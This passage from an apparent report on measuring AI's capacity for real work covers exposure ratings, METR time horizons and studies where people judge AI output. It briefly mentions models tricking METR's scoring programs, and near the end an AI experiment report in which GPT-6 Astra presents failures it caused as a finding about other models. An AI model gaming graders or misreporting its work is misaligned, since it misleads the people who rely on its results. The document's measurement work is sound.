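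Gao and Huang acknowledge that the values in the grid are also guesses. When they tried a more permissive grid and a stricter one, the ranking of occupations hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This is good evidence for the ranking, but the 4.4% still depends on the grid values. Both tests also kept the rule that the lowest activity decides, which probably matters more than those values. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's total is similarly sensitive, falling from 40.2% to 16.2% when the complexity limit is lowered from 2 to 1. They describe level 2 as within reach of current AI in most of the paper, but their timeline puts it about a year away.

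### One rating for many uses

Both methods give a task one set of scores, however many uses it has. A language model can translate text unaided, so translation should get a technical score of 3 under Gao and Huang's rubric. The risk score is about 1 for the cousin's email, which gives an index of 1.0. It might be 2 or 3 for the product page, for an index of 1.0 or 0.7, and it is 4 or 5 for the discharge sheet, for an index of 0.3 or 0. The model rating the task has to give one risk score for all three uses.

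Knowing the occupation helps somewhat. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters mostly saw activities without it, so they couldn't tell whether "Execute sales or other financial transactions" meant handling cash in a casino or confirming orders by email. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give their raters a full profile of the occupation. But a hospital translator may handle appointment reminders and discharge sheets on the same morning, and the profile can't separate those. (The survey of acceptable error rates in the previous section has the same problem, since it asked for one rate per task.)

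### Agreement and ageing

Raters agree fairly well on some questions, but less on risk. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran their procedure three times on 420 tasks, pairwise agreement was 75% before the models read each other's reasoning and 91% afterwards. That makes the procedure repeatable, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. In Gao and Huang's sample, the models' technical scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the experts' scores. For risk, the correlation was 0.53 with the managers and lawyers and 0.57 with the technologists. On the activities where the models disagreed most, the managers and lawyers rated the risk at 2.86 on average, compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang kept the models' scores, arguing that the grid already penalises risk.

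Much of the agreement between exposure scores is about physical work, which text models clearly can't do. The scores agree much less about desk work, where exposure is harder to judge. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models rate 17,951 tasks with a new rubric. Their ratings correlated with β at 0.91 to 0.92, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 without the tasks that need physical work. Some drop is normal when the range of tasks narrows, but this one is large. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga similarly found that a rule that calls every task with a physical component "not exposed" and everything else "exposed" matches 81% of GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

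Raters also disagree about the overall level of exposure. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 rubric with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the average of eight models for this reason. Averaging makes the result steadier, but it can't show which model was right.

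The 2023 ratings are also out of date. They were based on a model that could read about 2,000 words of text and couldn't see images or use other software. Researchers still use them. For example, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) uses GPT-4's original ratings, though it notes that they don't record anyone completing a task with AI. The task lists are outdated too. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that O\*NET still lists developing film as a task for photographers and pasting up layouts by hand as a task for graphic designers. Their whole rating procedure costs less than $100, so new ratings are cheap. But using a new model changes both the rater and the technology being rated, so it is hard to tell how much of any increase is real progress.

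### Comparing the scores with actual use

The best argument for exposure scores is that no other method covers the whole economy. Testing AI on thousands of tasks would require realistic inputs, an acceptance standard and competent judges for each one. Even the studies in which workers rate actual AI outputs, discussed later, cover only some of these tasks. Expert ratings can at least suggest which tasks to test first, provided they match what happens at work well enough.

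Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared these ratings with a national survey. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation, picked the ones they did, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it in their jobs.

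Across occupations, β explained 40% of the variation in use, and a version that gives full weight to tasks needing additional software explained 50%. A score that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT, explained 53%, while one from 2018 explained less than 1%. Across tasks, the three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score explained between 7% and 44%.

Some predictions based on exposure scores were far off. They implied that 54% of receptionists would be using AI, but only 7.6% were, and that 20% of construction equipment operators would be, but 61% were. Figures for single occupations are rough, since some had as few as 20 respondents. AI use was also well below the prediction for prescribing medical treatments and for checking documents for accuracy or compliance. Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability limit AI use in such work. If so, the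 scores are inaccurate partly because they leave out the application, but the survey can't separate these causes from others, such as workers' technical skills.

Low use doesn't prove a score wrong, since Eloundou and colleagues never claimed to predict adoption. A survey of workers also misses tasks that AI has taken over completely. If a company's phone system answers every call, there is no receptionist left to report using AI. Workers who say they use AI for a task may still check and correct everything it produces. The survey therefore tests how well the scores predict assistance, but offers little evidence about automation.

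The scores also predict little about individual workers' use of AI. The activity a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and the exposure score alone explains less than 3%. Accounting for who the worker is raises the 11% to 44%, but age, sex, race and education explain little of this. Experience may matter more. Among current users in similar jobs, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for more of their tasks, though keen users may simply have started sooner.

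## Task benchmarks: time horizons at different success rates

The ratings in the previous section are opinions about what AI could do. A benchmark measures how often an AI succeeds by having it do tasks and scoring the results. But the success rate depends on the mix of tasks. A model may pass 70% of one set of programming problems and 20% of a harder set, and a manager can't tell from either number which jobs to give the model.

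METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

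A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

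### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, 228 in the version it released in January 2026. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human between a second and about 30 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer.

METR then pays experts to do the tasks while being timed, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The experts have about five years' experience on average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest.

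METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, where only five of the 31 expected to take eight hours or more have them.

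Next, each model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

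Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### GPT-5 at several success rates

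For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and is long out of date.

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 for a 137-minute task (50%) and 4 to 1 for a 25-minute task (80%). The natural logarithm of the odds therefore falls by 1.39 when a task gets 5.5 times longer, which is a slope of about −1.9 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in length. The table extends the curve to higher success rates.

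| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 min | extrapolation |
| 95% | 4 min | extrapolation |
| 99% | 29 seconds | extrapolation |

In the invented translation example, the break-even success rate was 92.7% for the shop's product page and 98.96% for the hospital's discharge sheet. There is no reason to think translation follows GPT-5's curve for software, but if it did, the shop could automate jobs of up to about six minutes and the hospital jobs of up to about half a minute.

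METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the estimate a lot. By the rule from the section on error costs, it takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show that a success rate is above 99%, and METR's whole suite has fewer tasks than that. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at a similar pace to each other.

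Another reason to doubt the half-minute estimate is that it assumes the model almost never fails at very easy tasks, but models occasionally do. Suppose GPT-5 failed 1 in 200 tasks no matter how short they were. A curve through the same two points would then give a 99% horizon of about 14 seconds. If GPT-5 failed 1 in 100, no task would be short enough for it to exceed 99% success, and the curve would give no 99% horizon.

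A low success rate can still be good enough if failures are easy to catch. Suppose a free and perfect test rejects every wrong answer, and a person then does the job instead. Trying the AI first costs a + (1 − p)h, where p is the AI's success rate, a is its fee and h here is the person's fee. This saves money whenever p is greater than a/h. If the person charges $20 and the AI costs $1, the AI only has to succeed more than 5% of the time. The 50% horizon is therefore a cautious guide to what is worth trying for a programmer with thorough tests, but it is of very little use for output that takes effect unchecked.

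A 50% success rate can reflect luck on each attempt or differences between tasks, and METR finds some of both. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AIs. If each run were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but they counted 83%. So a firm that tests a model on its own recurring task may well find that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and the firm can't predict which from the time horizon.

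### Horizons in 2026

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model was passing most of the suite, leaving few long tasks that it might fail. In May, METR added a notice that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

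METR published a new assessment on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, since that is METR's usual headline figure.

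A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If this trend continues and newer models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's, the best models would go from succeeding at half the tasks of a given length to succeeding at 80% of them in roughly nine months, and at 99% in roughly two years and five months. The 99% estimate is much weaker because it also relies on the extrapolation to 99%.

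### Work that is harder to score

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company or its history, and have answers that a program can check. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time for the same work.

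In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later it found that their performance dropped substantially when it graded the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported faults in real programs. The people who maintain those programs rejected half of the fixes that had passed the tests, because of poor code or broken conventions. If a model passes the tests 80% of the time and maintainers turn down half of what passes, its success rate by their acceptance standard is 40%. (Maintainers turn down human contributions too, so not all of this gap is between AI and people.)

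Horizons also differ greatly between fields, although METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works. On questions about videos, METR found that the time a person needed barely predicted whether an AI would succeed. A study of tasks rated by workers, covered in the next section, likewise found a much flatter curve of success against task length than METR's.

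The November assessment included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics but badly where success is hard to define or takes a long time to show. Two tasks are a small sample, but they resemble much professional work more closely than a programming exercise does.

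In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI at work inside their own companies. He puts the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, not measured by METR. Error in that conversion could account for some of the gap, so the factor of 133 is best treated as very rough. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the gap with OpenAI shrank to a factor of 33. A later section covers the companies' records.

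### How firm the numbers are

METR found a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. In March 2026, a researcher there reworked the estimates in several ways. The table shows the effects on recent models, whose estimates depend most on assumptions because their horizons are closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
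|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | down about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | up about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% | smaller |
| Leaving out public tasks | mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | usually down |

The first two changes bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together, which makes the curve steeper and lengthens the horizons at very high success rates. If GPT-5's 50% horizon were really a quarter shorter and its 80% horizon one and a half times as long, the same formula would give a 99% horizon of about 3.6 minutes instead of half a minute.

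Failures on easy tasks have a large effect on time horizon estimates. When the researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Both changed because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures. For a buyer who needs high reliability, the 80% horizon and the easy failures are probably more useful than the headline 50% horizon.

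The researcher thought that the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. That choice is already the reason confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on such contests. METR has since added tasks, and when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite, the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

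Models may also have seen the answers in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the suite, carry some risk of this, and that solutions to about a third are in the training data. METR partly addresses this by recalculating the horizons without the tasks it has made public. For most models, the 50% horizon barely changes. Opus 4.6's drops from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. But this check doesn't remove private tasks whose solutions are somewhere on the internet.

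The human times are also uncertain. METR's experts are new to each task, which makes their times longer than an insider's, but bonuses for speed and the exclusion of failed attempts make them shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The pace of progress is therefore much better established than any single horizon, although a company deciding what to automate today needs to know the horizon.

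### Whether equal steps are equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a statistical method used in standardised exams to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability from which questions each candidate answered correctly. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve whose slope can vary to fit the data.

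The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a typical half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one, and raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To check that the flat stretch was real, they left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on those from the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than the standard method's on all twelve measures, and much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those AIs, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

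This also affects estimates of reliability. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is just inside the flat stretch. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, giving GPT-5 5-minute tasks instead of 25-minute ones would improve its success rate much less than the table above suggests, and the extrapolated 90% horizon of 9 minutes is probably too long.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR's method doesn't assume that growth, because it fits the curves without using release dates. They also found that the AIs' estimated abilities, suitably rescaled, almost exactly match METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks, even where it is a poor guide to the length in minutes of the tasks AIs can do. They warn that the relation could bend again for tasks longer than 30 hours.

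Horizons also don't show when a failure happens within a task. GPT-5's curve gives a success rate of about 76% on 34-minute tasks. If four such tasks were independent, GPT-5 would complete all of them only 33% of the time, but the curve gives 50% for a single task four times as long. So a long task in the suite doesn't behave like a chain of separate short ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that horizon data can reveal how failures build up inside a task only if the early steps of long tasks are comparable to those of short ones, which they weren't in a controlled experiment. To decide when someone should check on an agent, an organisation needs records of individual steps.

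### Using human success rates instead

The 50% and 80% thresholds are arbitrary, and people sometimes fail at these tasks too. An alternative is to find the longest task at which a model succeeds as often as an expert does. As a hypothetical example, if experts succeeded 70% of the time at every task length, GPT-5's horizon would be about 48 minutes, compared with 9 minutes if they succeeded 90% of the time.

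This is closer to the break-even success rate, which is the human success rate minus an allowance for the money saved. But METR's human failure rates may overstate how often people fail in their own jobs. Its experts work without context and have a financial reason to hurry, while an employee can ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next day. A model could match the experts in METR's tests and still fail more often than the person it would replace.

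## Real work judged by people who would have to accept it

Unlike most of METR's tasks, most work has no program that can check it. Somebody reads the report or looks at the drawing and decides whether to use it. Several research groups have therefore shown AI output to people who make such decisions, or to people who imagine making them. Their results depend heavily on the acceptance standard the judges apply.

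### One set of answers, three pass rates

The largest study of this kind, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers from experienced workers. The researchers started with the tasks in O\*NET and kept the 63% on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for each task that included all the necessary information. In one, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a table of five, with two tax rates, half-price appetisers and a gift card.

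The researchers gave the scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and told them to answer in at most 700 words. The raters were Americans on the online platform Prolific who had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. Each rater first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative of the task, then scored answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

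Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | at most about 10% |
| 4–6 | Useful after a person edits it | at least about 30% |
| 7 | Usable as it is, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable as it is, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable as it is, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

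The same answers therefore have a success rate of 60% if the standard is minimally sufficient work, 49.7% if it is average work and 27% if it is superior work. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) summarises the study as showing that AI can already complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits, which is the range for the lowest standard. A firm that sells its reports on their quality might need a score of 9, and the same models fall short of that nearly three times out of four.

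These rates can't be used directly in the cost model. Among answers that need edits, the score doesn't distinguish clumsy ones from dangerous ones. The raters also never scored any human work. The break-even success rate depends on how often people fail, and nobody knows what share of ordinary workers' output these raters would have accepted without edits, though it is probably well below 100%.

### Why success barely falls with length

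Raters also estimated how long each scenario would take a person, with a median of 2.75 hours. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of a minimally sufficient answer by 0.27. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08 in METR's original data, and the curve for GPT-5 in the previous section was steeper still. The next table applies the drops of 0.27 and 1.08 to an imaginary model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

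| Length of task | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

With the steeper slope, a manager could raise the success rate from 60% to 80% by giving the model tasks about eight times shorter. With the flatter one, the tasks would have to be about 4,300 times shorter, or less than a second long. Splitting office work into smaller pieces may therefore do little for reliability. In this study, the success rate depends far more on the acceptance standard than on task length. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to superior lowers the success rate by 33 percentage points, while making a task a hundred times longer lowers it by about 13.

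Mertens and colleagues offer one interpretation of the slope. A task may contain critical steps that each depend on the last, and a model can get through only so many before it makes a fatal mistake. Success then falls steeply with length if longer tasks contain many more such steps, but slowly if they mostly contain more text of the same kind.

They also tested several duller explanations for the gap with METR. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which models almost always pass, but leaving out the shortest ones only reduced the slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling many models could flatten a curve, but the curves for single models were mostly just as flat. Errors in the estimated times could also flatten it, although the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. (Some flattening from this source is likely, since nearly all raters guessed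 the time after reading the AI's answers.)

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is the type of work. METR's tasks tend to have one right result, such as finding a particular bug, while many of the tasks in the Mertens study have a range of acceptable answers. But subject matter alone can't be the reason, because computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, have a slope of −0.29, hardly steeper than the average.

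The format of the test may matter more. In one scenario, which would take a person about a week, the task is to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm, with a budget of $150,000 and staff on three shifts at two sites. A person would presumably spend much of that week talking to people and finding out what the firm needs. The model gets all of this information in a paragraph and replies in at most 700 words, the same limit as for a half-hour task. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if anything, makes long tasks harder for the models. It could also make them easier by leaving out the parts where long projects go wrong.

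Because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task at which a model reaches a given success rate. For the leading models, that length doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. Because this measure is so sensitive, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

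If this continued, the leading models would produce minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to slow. But the newest model in their data is from August 2025, and the tests below show very large gains since then. Even the optimistic projection would reach the break-even rate for the shop's product page (92.7%) on only some tasks. It would not reach the rate for the hospital's discharge sheet (about 99%) on any.

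### What the raters couldn't see

Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out physical work, so the 69% covers only what a repairer can do in writing, such as explaining a fault or planning a job.

Raters could catch some errors from the text alone. One rater noticed that a model had billed two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 at happy hour. Another model described its weekend roster for a hotel as meeting the limit on working hours, although it had not added up the hours, and the rater marked that down too.

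Other failures show up only after someone uses the work. A person reading a training plan can tell whether it covers the points in the request, but not whether the firm's new supervisors will stay. A lawyer who likes a contract clause in a survey doesn't find out whether it holds up in a dispute. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the ratings they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. This probably improved the data a good deal, but raters still faced no consequences, such as a client's complaint, for approving a bad answer.

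The discharge sheet from the first section would be a hard case for this method. The Spanish reads well, and the missing sentence about cold or blue fingers leaves no visible gap. A rater who judged the sheet as a piece of writing might well give it an 8.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real transaction. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include architecture, video, product design, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

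An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI's version passes only if most of them judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

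In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Many of the failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and 18% had problems such as corrupted or empty files. The largest group, 46%, was simply of poor quality. (A deliverable could have several of these faults.)

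Progress since then has been very fast. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 of 240 projects, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety now gives each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work before the first one submits it. A firm that buys the whole system benefits whether the models or the set-up improved, but the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

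The previous section's rule for trying the AI first gives a rough test of whether these success rates are high enough to save money. If someone can reliably spot failures at little cost, trying the AI first saves money on average when its success rate exceeds its fee divided by the person's fee. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If Fable 5 spent the full amount, it would need to succeed 24% of the time on the average project, at $633, and 75% of the time on the median project, at $200. Its success rate of 15.8% is too low for both. A rate of 41.3% at the same cost would be high enough for the average project but not for the median one.

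Evaluators in this test took 11.4 minutes on average to check the work, a tiny fraction of the time the projects took. But they could compare the AI's version with a professional's, which a real client who hires an AI instead of a freelancer can't do. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. Errors like this are harder to catch than an empty file, so the share of errors caught could fall as the models improve.

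Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The best model now passes on about two projects in five, which makes agreement a better test of the rule. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

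In the index's tests of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything they rose slightly. The times came from the people who did the work, and the agents had to deliver complete files instead of short texts. This is fairly good evidence that the flat slope in the MIT study isn't just a product of its format, although Fable 5 passed on only about 38 projects, too few for a precise curve. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

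The 41.3% applies to the projects tested, not to freelance work as a whole. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking with the client or working in a team. They also left out search-engine optimisation, where results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The acceptance rule always counts the professional's version as a success, although real clients sometimes refuse work or ask for changes. It may also be too strict for a client who would accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price.

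### Single tasks and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval, which also appeared in autumn 2025, compares AI output with professionals' work in 44 occupations. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the models were already close to human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% that autumn. Both tests compare AI output with a professional's work, so most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work they cover. GDPval measures fairly specific tasks, while the Remote Labor Index measures whole projects with many kinds of files.

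Matching professionals in a comparison also doesn't show that the work is acceptable. If judges prefer the AI's memo to a professional's half the time, both memos may be good enough to send, or neither may be. A hospital could learn from such a test whether switching from its staff to the AI would make the average document better or worse, but it couldn't derive an error rate.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far more projects than people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about five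 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. An automated judge can therefore show which model is better, but its pass rate is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a model.

### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, the research group quoted earlier on automation forecasts, tests models on its own work, so the graders are close to the people who would have to publish the output. The project grew out of a one-person trial, *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which AI failed every task.

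Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the expanded test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and study design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

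Epoch graded the results against rubrics listing the requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. A month later, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

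Epoch couldn't use any of these outputs as they were, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that AI had automated 65% of Epoch's work. The items on a rubric also differ in difficulty and importance. If a discharge sheet had ten requirements, nine about grammar, medical terms and layout and one about completeness, the sheet without the warning about cold or blue fingers would score 90%.

One failed item can also ruin the items that depend on it. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone at Epoch would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, however well the rest of the report met the rubric.

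The 65% doesn't measure the share of working time saved either. AI may meet the easy requirements and miss the slow ones, or it may write code that would have taken a person days but fail on a judgement that takes an experienced person ten minutes. The time saved also depends on how long it takes to find the faults, since they aren't marked in the output.

A model can meet every requirement on very few tasks even when its average score is fairly high. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real requirements aren't independent, but the gap also appears in actual tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks built around projects lasting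 several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

Epoch used to include making a basic chart among its tasks, but removed it because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate is high enough, presumably because a bad chart is easy to recognise and quick to remake.

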